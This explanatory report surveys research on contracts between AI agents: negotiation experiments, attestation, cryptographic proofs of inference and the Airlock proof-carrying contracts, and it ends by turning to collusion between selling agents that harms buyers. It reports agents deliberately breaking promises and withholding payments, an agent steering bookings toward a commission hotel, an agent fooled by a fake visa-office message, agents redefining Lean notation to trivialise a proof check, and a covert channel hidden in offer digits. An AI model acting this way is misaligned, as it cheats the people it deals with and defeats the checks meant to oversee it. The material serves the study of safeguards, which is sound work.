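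The aquarium could promise a fair price, but it would still gain just as much by breaking that promise. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) add that promises between AI agents are worth especially little, because people can start and stop agents at will and an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. A contract gives both agents, and any outside authority that has to intervene, a single statement of what the agents agreed to.

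A contract can still fail to solve the problem. The supplier's example comes from *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played buyer and seller. In some games, the contract gave the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and ruled out a sale at any other price. The buyer then buys only if the seller has adapted the unit, in which case the seller earns $7,000. Sellers adapted in all 288 of these games, but in none of the 864 games where the agents had no contract, a non-binding reference price, or an option that the buyer could ignore to make its own offer.

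People are less consistent than the agents. In a 2011 laboratory experiment with the same numbers, sellers invested in 41.5 per cent of pairs without a contract and in 67.2 per cent with the option that buyers could ignore, perhaps because people feel entitled to the price in the contract and may reject an offer far below it. Yao and colleagues made low offers to 768 seller agents that had already paid for the adaptation, and all of them accepted. The human and AI experiments used different procedures, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But the agents' behaviour barely changed when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit.

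The same option can also prevent an investment. When the seller named the final price, every seller adapted without a contract, because sellers could charge almost the full $22,000. With the option in place, the buyer could insist on $15,000 for an adapted unit, which left the seller $7,000. The seller could get about $10,000 for an unadapted unit, so no seller adapted. A clause that principals know from human contracts may therefore have no effect or cause harm when agents use it.

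### A board game with broken promises

Researchers wrote the contracts in those games, but Wyse and colleagues built CT-Bench to see what happens when agents write their own. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom right. The start and goal squares are green, and the other squares are half red and half blue. To move onto a square, a player must give up one chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue chips, and each also has 2 green chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it gets nothing.

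The 80 boards come in three types. On independent boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips. On mutually dependent boards, each player needs two chips from the other. On asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version of the game, players cannot swap chips directly. They can only promise to pay for a certain number of each other's moves, and they can later refuse to pay. The instructions told each agent to be selfish and to cooperate only if that raised its own score.

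The following board is mutually dependent. The table leaves blank the squares on neither player's route.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | start | blue | | |
| **2** | blue | red | | |
| **3** | red | blue | | |
| **4** | blue | red | blue | goal |

Red plans to take the path B1, B2, B3, B4 and C4 to the goal, so it needs three blue chips. Blue plans to take A2, A3, A4, B4 and C4, so it needs two red chips. If they promise each other exactly these chips and both keep their word, Red ends with 11 chips and 75 points, and Blue with 9 chips and 65 points.

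But once Blue has passed B4, it needs nothing more from Red. Red still needs a blue chip when it stands on B4, because all three neighbouring squares are blue. If Blue refuses, it keeps a chip and ends with 70 points, while Red is stuck and gets 0. A Red player that expects this has no reason to help Blue move in the first place.

Without contracts, the agents broke 32 per cent of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

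### Three kinds of contract

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move, giving them at most eight turns to agree. They compared three forms of contract.

In the *compiled contract*, the agents agree on which squares each will give chips for. A separate language model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the agreement into structured data that a program can execute, and both agents must approve the result. One entry might list the square C4, Blue as the giver, Red as the receiver and blue as the colour. When Red moves to C4, the software takes a blue chip from Blue. A giver with no chip of that colour left immediately scores zero for the game.

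The *plain-language contract* starts with the same negotiation but uses the whole conversation as the contract, without condensing it. At each move, Qwen-3-235B reads the conversation and decides whether the agents agreed to cover that square.

The *points contract* is a form of side payment and does not cover any squares. The agents agree how many points each player will give the other out of the 20 it earns if it reaches the goal, and the software transfers them at the end.

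Two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated a compiled contract for the board above. Red's first draft offered a red chip for a blue square, and its second offered a red chip for the green goal. Blue corrected both mistakes. Blue also claimed that it could finish alone by a longer route, which is impossible on a mutually dependent board, and Red accepted this claim. To persuade Blue, Red added a green chip to its offer, which Blue didn't need because Blue already had two.

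In the final contract, Blue pays for Red's moves to B1, B3 and C4, and Red pays for Blue's moves to A3, B4 and the goal. Each player uses six chips, three on its own moves and three on the other's, and ends with 10 chips and 70 points. Their joint total of 140 is the highest possible. The extra green chip happened to make the split equal, because it balanced Red's third blue chip. Blue can no longer stop Red at C4.

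### What the contracts changed

The table gives averages for six models on all boards, except the last column, which covers only asymmetric boards. Joint reward is the players' combined score as a share of 140.

| Contract | Joint reward | Both players finish | Both do better than they could alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 10% |
| Plain language | 0.75 | 57% | 9% |
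| Compiled | 0.89 | 79% | 6% |

Only the compiled contract clearly helped, and it did so for three of the six models. Joint reward rose from 0.52 to 0.82 for Qwen-3-30B, from 0.66 to 0.90 for Qwen-3-235B and from 0.72 to 0.88 for GPT-4.1. It changed by 0.02 or less for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two Llama models, which had done better than the other three without a contract. All six models date from 2025. Wyse and colleagues mostly ran one game per board for each model and contract, but they ran five with GPT-4.1, and the contracts ranked in the same order.

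The compiled contract did not make the agents much more honest. They still broke 29 per cent of the promises they made during play, but they made 38 per cent fewer promises because the software now handled many of the transfers.

On asymmetric boards, the compiled contract raised the average score of the weaker player, Blue, by 68 per cent, while the stronger player, Red, had no statistically significant gain. A self-interested Red therefore has little reason to sign it. Red could have asked Blue to cover some of Red's moves in return for help, but in 49 per cent of these contracts each player covered the same number of squares.

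The points contract should suit asymmetric boards better, because Blue can give Red points for its help. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded all 20 of Blue's finishing points for a single red chip. Blue offered 5, then proposed 15 but added in the same message that it would accept 18. Red held out for 18 and got it. Red loses 5 points by giving up a chip, so it would gain 13 overall if Blue finished.

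Yet GPT-4.1 agreed to a points contract in every game, and on asymmetric boards the two players never both did better than they could have alone. Side payments worked best in the simple games of Tewolde and colleagues, where each payment depended directly on a single move. In CT-Bench, Red receives its payment only if Blue finishes, so Red must see that covering a square now will earn it points many moves later. The models probably often missed this link between the move and the later payment.

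GPT-4.1's results also show that visibility can hurt the weaker player. The stronger player negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points when each player could see the other's position, chips and best route, compared with 5.1 when they could not.

### Partners that keep their word, and partners that don't

In the main experiment, each model played against a copy of itself. Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models on mutually dependent boards. The table shows average scores, with the first player's score listed first.

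| First player / second player | No contract | Compiled contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 / 8.0 | 54.0 / 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B / GPT-4.1 | 51.5 / 3.2 | 65.2 / 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 / 60.5 | 60.0 / 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / GPT-4.1 | 63.0 / 70.5 | 60.8 / 59.0 |

When Qwen-3-30B played first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1. It typically used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped cooperating. When it played second, it broke all 31 of its promises. The compiled contract raised GPT-4.1's score against Qwen-3-30B from almost nothing to about 50.

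Claude Haiku 4.5 kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 scored about 10 points less against Haiku with a contract than without one. GPT-4.1 had broken 28 of its 109 promises to Haiku, so its score may have fallen partly because it no longer profited from cheating. But Haiku also scored lower with a contract when it played against itself, at 65 instead of 70. Contracts seem to be useful mainly when an agent has reason to distrust its partner.

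### Why the plain-language contract did worse

On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 79 per cent of games with a compiled contract, 61 per cent with no contract and only 46 per cent with a plain-language contract.

The terms were about equally good in both forms, with the contract covering an average of 1.3 squares for each player. But each player needs two chips from the other on these boards, so most pairs still had to arrange something during play. Agents with a compiled contract proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and agreed on 1.4, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 for agents with a plain-language contract. Agents treated a contract that covered part of the route as if it covered all of it. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time if it was in plain language and 74 per cent if it was compiled.

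The model that judged the moves could also have been at fault. Wyse and colleagues found 3 errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, and in each it had mistaken a square for a nearby one. This check could not detect moves that the contract covered but the judge refused. But agents made about as many moves under plain-language contracts as under compiled ones, so wrongful refusals were probably rare.

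The experiment doesn't show that English is worse than code, because only the agents with a compiled contract had a short summary, which they approved and could consult during the game. Such a summary makes a missing square easier to notice. Agents with a plain-language contract had only a long conversation full of rejected offers. A fairer test would give both agents a short English summary to sign.

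### A theorem for agents that learn by trial and error

Earlier work on contracts between AI agents used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to maximize reward. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, let these agents agree to binding transfers of reward under conditions fixed in advance. They prove that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough set of contracts, *every* subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. This is stronger than the theorem of Tewolde and colleagues, under which cooperation is one equilibrium among others.

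The data swap shows how a contract can rule out the bad equilibria. Suppose the first firm's agent proposes a contract that the second can only accept or reject. If the second rejects it, both defect and each firm gets 1. The first agent proposes that any defector pays the other firm 2, and that the second firm also pays the first 0.9 in any case. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The first firm ends with 2.9 and the second with 1.1, so the second agent accepts. Because the first agent can always make an offer like this, it never has to settle for mutual defection. In *CoopEval*, the agents voted on contracts at the same time, so neither had this power.

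The theorem guarantees a large total but not a fair division. The first agent can increase its own share by reducing the second firm's until it is barely above 1, which is what that firm would get if both defected.

Haupt and colleagues tested their approach in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. Wyse and colleagues point out that the agents in this line of work bargained only over a number in a fixed contract, such as the size of a fine. LLM agents can propose any terms they can put into words, but no theorem guarantees that they will find good ones.

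### What the terms leave out

In CT-Bench, the board never changes, and the agents know every rule before they negotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* why contracts outside such games almost always have gaps. They wrote about the goals people give to AI systems, but drew on decades of research into ordinary contracts.

One of their examples is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties surely didn't mean that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Software that releases $200 when 100 pounds arrive would pay even if the peas were rotten.

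Some gaps are oversights, while others remain because covering an event is not worth the effort or because no outsider could verify that it happened. In the hold-up game, for example, no court could check whether the seller had adapted the unit. A party may also keep quiet on purpose to avoid giving away information. A seller's agent that asks for a clause about late delivery, for instance, reveals that it expects to be late.

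People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If someone puts a vase in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for the damage or losing the job. A language model that interprets a plain-language contract could apply such unwritten rules, whereas a list of squares and chips cannot. CT-Bench did not test this advantage, and Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that compiled contracts may do worse when agents can't foresee every outcome.

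Another solution is to leave the gap and renegotiate when the unexpected happens, but this brings back the hold-up problem, because whichever side has already invested will bargain from a weak position. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, the option protected the seller only when the rules did not allow a new price. A contract that nobody can reopen is also risky. Hammond and colleagues warn that binding commitments by AI systems can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high. An independent adjudicator who fills only the gaps would partly avoid both problems, but both sides would have to trust the adjudicator.

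Frydlinger and Hart (2019), in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, suggest writing general principles such as fairness and integrity into the contract. Their proposal relies on most people's inclination to follow widely accepted norms. The seller agents that accepted every low offer give little reason to expect that inclination in current LLM agents acting for a business.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated 11-week catering contracts in plain language, with uncertain ingredient prices and spoilage in some versions. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15 per cent of the deals left at least one side worse off than no deal. None of the contracts included a clause for unexpected events, such as carrying a shortfall over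 to the next delivery. The models added such clauses when told to, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil.

Nothing enforced these contracts. In a separate test with ready-made contracts, the models played against partners programmed to honour the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, had the highest rate. It typically withheld the last payment once the caterer had delivered everything. Easier contracts did not reduce the breaches, so most were evidently deliberate.

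Telling the models not to break the contract first, or telling them that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the rate to between 3 and 13 per cent. It also reduced their earnings, so not every principal would give such instructions. A caterer would be safer under an arrangement that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, in which the customer deposits the money at the start and software releases it on proof of delivery.

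## Enforcing an agreement by proofs and attested software

The customer's deposit protects the caterer only if the machine's owner runs the software both sides agreed would release it, and the customer's agent cannot reach the money any other way. Both sides therefore need to check that the program they were shown is the one running, and that each action keeps to the agreed terms.

### How attestation works

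Attestation relies on an enclave, a protected area that the chip isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how a company can use one to show that its agent runs behind a particular safety filter, without revealing the agent:

1. The company loads an open-source wrapper program containing the filter into the enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code.
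2. The wrapper loads the company's private agent and passes everything the agent receives or sends through the filter.
3. A user sends a request and the agent answers. The wrapper computes a second fingerprint from the request and the answer together.
4. The chip signs a document containing both fingerprints.
5. The user works out what both fingerprints should be, compares them with the document, and checks the signature.

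If everything matches, the answer to this request came from an agent behind that filter. Each request gets a new signed document, so the company cannot attach an old one to a different answer.

In an open-source game, attestation can show that each player runs the program it submitted. A firm that submits DupocBot and runs it in an enclave cannot replace it with a defector without changing the fingerprint. This makes the deviation detectable, and it is undetectable deviations that make cooperation impossible in the data swap. Both firms need this protection, and they may use different hardware. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a protocol that lets Intel and AMD enclaves verify each other.

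### What attestation leaves open

A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show what the program will do. People can work that out by reading a strategy a few lines long, but not by inspecting a large language model. An attested model may still misread a contract or follow an instruction hidden in an email, and an attested filter may still let harmful messages through.

The hardware can fail too. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists attacks that have extracted secrets from enclaves by timing the processor's cache, observing which parts of memory a program uses, or exploiting instructions that the processor runs before determining whether they are needed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's H100 documentation excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the chip's protections.

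That exclusion matters greatly when two firms deal with each other. A cloud company usually gains nothing by tampering with a customer's enclave, but a firm that hosts its own attested agent has physical access to the machine and a reason to cheat. The firms could use a neutral data centre, but they would then have to trust its staff.

Few companies can offer this kind of evidence yet. According to noze, the evidence a company can show an auditor today is a log, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not record calls to its models by default. In 2025, Anthropic published a design in which a server releases keys only to machines whose start-up software matches a known measurement, but called it "just a sketch".

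### Agents that call someone else's model

Many agents don't run their own language model. Instead, the company behind the agent runs a small program that sends prompts to a model provider and acts on the replies. The company can change a prompt, invent a reply, or write the agent's messages itself. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

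The proposed remedy is a verifiable execution trace that records each of the agent's outputs, the tools it called and what they returned, with evidence for every step. A separate document lists the agent's model and tools and explains how to check each one. Anyone with this document can check whether an output came from the agent it describes.

An agent's host can provide evidence of a model's reply by using a notarised connection to the model provider. The host and an independent notary jointly handle the host's end of the encrypted connection, and neither can complete it alone. The host sees the text, while the notary sees only encrypted data and signs a commitment to it. The host can later reveal part of the conversation, such as the reply, without revealing its password, and others can check that part against the notary's signature. The model provider doesn't have to change anything.

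A direct request to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds. With a notary, the first message in a conversation took 2.5 seconds. The time rose to 6.6 seconds by the 32nd message because each request resends the whole conversation. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically less than threefold, but by the 32nd message it was higher for four of the five models they tested. They suggest summarising the history to shorten it. Their demonstration agent, which trades cryptocurrency, took 5.8 seconds per decision with notarised replies, which is fast enough for occasional trades.

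Both the notary and the model provider have to be honest, since the provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model. The host can also ask the model for twenty replies, each with valid evidence, and show only the one it likes, or present an old reply as new. A seller's host could use either trick to steer a negotiation without forging anything.

### Proving what a model computed

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular reply, without relying on a notary or chip maker. In symbols, the server proves that

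y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the reply, W the model's weights, x the prompt and r the random seed used to choose words. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, derives the seed from a number that the client supplies. The server therefore cannot keep changing the seed until it gets a reply it likes.

The proof requires an exactly defined computation, but ordinary models round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic with every rounding step fixed in advance. For Qwen2.5-32B, the converted model and the original agree on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) 86.3 per cent of the time. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a standard knowledge test. The proof covers only the converted model, so the server must also use that version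 for its customers.

Proving a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 mebibytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs reveal enough to reconstruct a secret model. Solberg therefore recommends this version only for models whose weights are already public.

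Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, keeps the weights hidden. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, and its proofs are only about 19 megabytes, but by default each proof covers a single token. FlashProve also does not check how the server makes random choices or detect when the server cuts a reply short.

These systems perform better than some recent assessments suggest. Grigor and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs practical only for very small models. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a proving time of just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters and conclude that no method is strong enough for high-stakes agents at this scale. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than the system behind that figure. A proof that takes a minute and a half is still too slow for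 every message in a negotiation, but it would be acceptable for a single decision that settles a large payment.

### Waiting for somebody to object

Accepting a result unless somebody challenges it takes less computation than proving every result. In *TAO* (2025), the party that runs the model commits to the model, the input and the output, and the result stands unless somebody objects before a deadline. If there is an objection, the two sides repeatedly narrow down where their calculations diverge until they reach a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A coordinator checks that operation, allowing for normal rounding differences, and penalises the side that was wrong.

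This works only if at least one honest challenger can repeat the computation and bothers to do so. Suppose a false result gains a firm 1, as defecting against a cooperator does in the data swap, and somebody checks it with probability q. If the penalty is P, cheating doesn't pay as long as

q · P > 1.

If challengers check one result in twenty, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain from cheating to deter it. But if nobody cheats, challengers earn nothing from checking and may stop, which makes cheating profitable again. The system therefore has to pay them to check even when they find nothing.

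Spot checks avoid the wait for a full proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to every intermediate value in the computation, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Checking these values takes 12 milliseconds but can miss an error elsewhere, so the guarantee is weaker than a full proof's.

| Method | What it establishes | What others must trust | Cost |
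|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A known program produced the output | The chip and its maker | Up to 7% slower on NVIDIA's Hopper chips |
| Notarised connection | A known service sent the reply | The notary and the model provider | 1.2 to 1.8 times the normal time for the first message, 1.9 to 7.9 times for the 32nd |
| Full cryptographic proof | A known model gives exactly this reply | Only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time |
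| Challenge period | Nobody disproved the result in time | At least one honest, active challenger | Little extra computing if nobody objects, plus the wait |
| Spot check | The opened values are consistent | That the check covers enough of the computation | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a 7-billion-parameter model's computation |

The figure for attestation comes from research that Schlegel and Sun cite, and the one for challenge periods is an estimate by Grigor and colleagues, so neither is directly comparable with the measured times in the other rows. Attestation seems the practical choice for most deals between companies for now, because it adds little overhead and works with any program. Full proofs make more sense where one model's verdict decides who gets paid.

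### An agent that can forget

Attested software can also commit to forgetting information, which people cannot do. The economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information: the buyer wants to inspect it before paying, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun give the example of a spy who wants to sell a list of names to the other side. A human buyer could promise to forget the list if the deal falls through, but couldn't keep that promise.

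A seller can let a buyer's software agent read information before purchase by placing the information in an enclave, where the agent reviews it and decides whether to buy. If the agent declines, the enclave deletes both the information and the agent's memory of it. Attestation lets the seller check beforehand that the program will do this and that no other copy can leave the enclave.

This could solve the data swap. Both firms put their files in an enclave, and each sends an agent to inspect the other's file. If both agents approve, the enclave releases the files. Otherwise it deletes its copies and both firms keep their 1 unit. A firm that submits a worthless file now ends with 1 instead of 3, so cheating gains nothing. The agents still have to recognise a good dataset.

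Schlegel and Sun model forgetting as a pill that leaves a player unable to distinguish situations it could tell apart before. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see it taken. In bargaining, forgetting past offers can prevent the long delays when each side tries to build a reputation for toughness. But forgetting doesn't always help both sides. In one application, a seller who can forget gets more money out of its buyers.

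The theory assumes that forgetting is complete, but an agent can leak information through its decision. If the buyer's agent can offer any price up to 9,999.99 euros, it can hide a six-digit code in the digits of an offer it expects the seller to reject. Allowing only "yes" or "no" at a fixed price would nearly close this channel. Forgetting also depends on the enclave keeping its contents secret, which the timing and memory attacks undermine. A host that copied the file during the inspection would still have it after the agent forgot.

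### A proof with every action

Even a perfectly attested agent that decides to cooperate has not yet sent the file. If its principal can still replace the file, or the agent can reverse its decision, the other firm has gained little. The software must therefore control the actions as well as the decision.

In the Proof-Carrying Contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues, a program called the Airlock enforces the contract. Both parties use attestation to check the Airlock's software before they sign, so in principle anyone can host it. The Airlock holds whatever the contract protects, such as money, documents and passwords. The agent runs in a sandbox and can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use one of the contract's tools.

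The contract contains clauses that must always hold and a goal that ends the contract when the agent reaches it. It also describes what each tool can do. With every request to use a tool, the agent submits a formal proof that the action cannot break a clause. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try again.

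The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. Let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in situation s. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's description, action i could lead from s to s′. The agent must prove, for every situation s that fits what it can see and in which the clauses hold, that

for every s′, if D(i, s, s′), then C(s′).

This covers situations during and after the action. The agent must also prove that the description allows at least one s′. Otherwise, an action the description does not cover would pass automatically.

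Prices or bookings may change while the agent writes a proof, so the agent chooses how long the proof should remain usable and proves that the action will be safe throughout that period. While the agent works, the Airlock keeps checking the contract and can end it on its own, for example when the deadline is close.

### A trip with a dishonest agent

The main example is the travel booking, in which a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The booking may cost at most 2,000 euros, including fees, and an agreed language model must rate the hotels at least 7. The Airlock holds the family's passport, which may go only to the consulate, and 300 euros for the agency's work.

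The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere because it pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It requests another and gets the same result because the Airlock has recorded the first rating. The Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent books the first night there for 900 euros. The proof for this booking is simple because nothing had been committed before and 900 is below 2,000.

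Then a fake message from the "visa office" asks the agent to send the passport to a different address. The agent believes the message and tries to send it, but the Airlock rejects the request because that address is not on the contract's list. The Airlock only checks whether each action complies with the contract's clauses, and does not detect the commission or the fraud. The agent also can't copy the passport's contents into an email, because it never sees them.

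The agent also asks for its payment too early and fails, because it cannot prove that the family has a visa. Once all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the proof succeeds and the Airlock pays the agency 300 euros. The family cannot refuse the payment. If the consulate had refused the visa, or 30 days had passed, the family would have got the money back.

Under such a contract, GPT-5.6 Sol could not have withheld the caterer's last payment. The trip illustrates how the system should work, but its proofs are schematic, so it doesn't show how well agents can use the system.

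### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking a proof is easier than finding one. To find a proof, an agent may have to try many approaches and invent intermediate steps, while the checker only confirms that each written step follows the rules. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the search to the untrusted agent, which keeps the trusted checker small. The proof can come from any source, including a specialised AI prover, because the checker rejects wrong proofs.

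The proofs also concern something simpler than those of DupocBot, which has to prove what another program will decide. Here, the agent only has to justify its next action. Nobody analyses the agent itself, so it can be a neural network that no one understands.

Many existing safeguards use a permission policy, a fixed set of rules about what an agent may do. Its author has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm, and tends to make the rules stricter than necessary. For example, a limit of 600 euros per night keeps a three-night trip within a 2,000-euro budget, but it also forbids one night at 900 and two at 500, which total only 1,900. The Airlock allows that plan because the agent can prove at each booking that the total stays within the budget.

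Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule could permit more than their proof requirement does, given the same tool descriptions and information. In practice, the agent benefits from this only if it can find the proofs. A permission policy doesn't require proofs from the agent, so an agent that is bad at finding them might get more done under a simple policy.

The Airlock also differs from a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and controls assets recorded there. A smart contract can hold and release digital money, but it can't stop an agent from emailing a passport to a stranger. The Airlock controls emails, bookings and documents, and can use a blockchain for payments. However, it may run on a single machine whose owner could attack the hardware, while a smart contract runs on many computers that must agree on the result.

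### What the theorems guarantee

The first main theorem states that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. It needs four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- The description of each tool includes everything that could happen while the tool runs.
- The Airlock's automatic steps start the contract in a situation where the clauses hold, and never break them afterwards.
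- The Airlock runs as designed.

A second theorem limits the contract to three possible endings: it never starts because its conditions are not met, the agent proves the goal and the agreed payment follows, or the Airlock closes the contract under the agreed conditions, for instance with a refund.

Both theorems concern the Airlock's records. To extend the guarantee to the real world, Ciliberto and colleagues add two assumptions: the records must remain true, and clauses that hold in the records must be enough to protect what the parties care about. They also assume that an agent can affect things only through the Airlock, so that the guarantee covers every possible agent, including a malicious one.

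If the contract has a deadline, the theorems also guarantee that payment or closure begins by then. They don't guarantee that a bank completes the transfer or that the agent ever books the trip, and an Airlock that rejected every request would still satisfy the first theorem.

The theorems have Lean proofs, but their assumptions must still hold in each real system. To reduce the work of ensuring this, Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for common tasks such as payments and bookings, each with its own proofs and a list of its assumptions.

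### Can an agent break such a commitment?

The paper's subtitle describes "commitments AI agents cannot break". Agents cannot break the written clauses if the assumptions hold, but a dishonest agent can still cheat the family in several ways.

*The clauses may be wrong.* Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Their own example has a similar gap, since its formal goal requires a hotel booking for each night but doesn't require all three hotels to be in the same city. The rating model might detect a hotel in the wrong place, but only if its instructions mention the destination.

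The contract also doesn't stop the agency from choosing hotels for their commissions. The Belvedere failed because of its rating. If the best-paying partner hotel had a rating of 7, the agent could book it for all three nights and spend the full 2,000 euros, even if a better hotel cost half as much. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having another AI agent check the draft contract for bad outcomes it would allow before anyone signs. This would probably catch the mismatched cities. The commission problem is harder because a clause against it would need a way to establish which hotel the family would have preferred.

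*The descriptions of the tools may be inaccurate.* The Airlock records each payment at its maximum amount before it sends the instruction, so late charges can't push the total over the budget as long as the payment company respects the maximum. If the company lets merchants charge 5 per cent more, the Airlock must count that, which leaves just under 1,905 euros to spend. If nobody knows about the extra 5 per cent, the family may pay too much even though every proof is correct. Similarly, a digital signature can show that a hotel sent a confirmation, but the hotel may still give the room to somebody else.

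*The judging model may be fooled.* A hotel can write its description to raise its rating from the model, and the resulting 8 counts as true under the contract. Recording the first rating prevents the agent from asking again about the same hotel with the same evidence, but the agent may still be able to submit new photos and reviews. If each new set has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly earning a bad hotel a 7, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend fixing what evidence the model is given, limiting the number of attempts, and testing the model on misleading examples before signing. A cryptographic proof could show that the agreed model gave the rating, but not that the rating was right.

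*The agent may get around the Airlock.* If the travel agency has another way into the payment account, its agent can spend money without any proof, and the Airlock's records become false. An agent that uses an outside company's model must send that company whatever it reads, including private messages, so the parties must decide whether the company may see this data. The parties also rely on attestation to know what the Airlock is running, so a hardware attack on the host's machine could defeat the whole arrangement.

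An agent can defeat a proof check if it can change the meaning of the notation in the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents did this to another system that used Lean, making a difficult statement trivial. The Airlock is designed to resist this by building each statement from the signed contract and ignoring any definitions the agent supplies. Using several independent checkers would further protect against an error in one of them.

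The theorems cover one agent under one contract. Suppose the travel agency passes the visa application to another company's agent, and both agents can charge the family's account. Each might stay within its own contract while the two together spend more than 2,000 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues leave shared resources and subcontracts to a second paper, though many deals between companies will need at least one of the two.

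One proposal is for the parties to agree before signing who is responsible for each assumption that nobody can prove, and what happens if it turns out to be false. The payment company, for example, could be responsible for respecting its limits. A deposit or insurance could then cover the loss. This brings back ordinary contracts and courts for the cases that the software can't handle, which seems unavoidable.

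### Evidence on cost

Ciliberto and colleagues leave four questions to a future evaluation: how often agents find the proofs they need, how long this takes, what it costs, and whether people can write contracts that mean what they intend. They also want the evaluation to count completed tasks, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything.

Agents can probably write the proofs needed in routine cases. A budget proof needs little more than addition, and existing software can often produce such proofs automatically. LLM agents also wrote most of the Lean proofs of Duclaux and colleagues, but they didn't have to finish before something changed, such as a hotel room selling out. If an agent's proof arrives too late, the Airlock doesn't run the action, and the agent has to start again from the current situation.

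The cost of writing contracts may matter more. Somebody has to describe every tool accurately enough for the proofs to apply to the real tool, and update the descriptions when a payment company or booking site changes its rules. For a three-night trip, that would cost far more than the 300 euros at stake unless thousands of customers shared the same modules. The first practical uses will therefore probably be standard transactions, such as payments with a spending limit, where one carefully checked contract can serve many people.

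## When cooperation between agents harms other people

Competing sellers can also use deposits and contracts to keep prices high, at the expense of buyers who have no say in the deal.

### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two firms' agents sell the same product, and each agent decides each day how many tonnes to sell. The price per tonne is 15 minus the total number of tonnes, and production costs nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, each agent sells 5 tonnes. In the table, the buyers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.

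| Tonnes sold (first / second firm) | Price | First firm earns | Second firm earns | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 / 3.75 | 6.25 | 31.3 | 23.4 | 38.3 |
| 3.75 / 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

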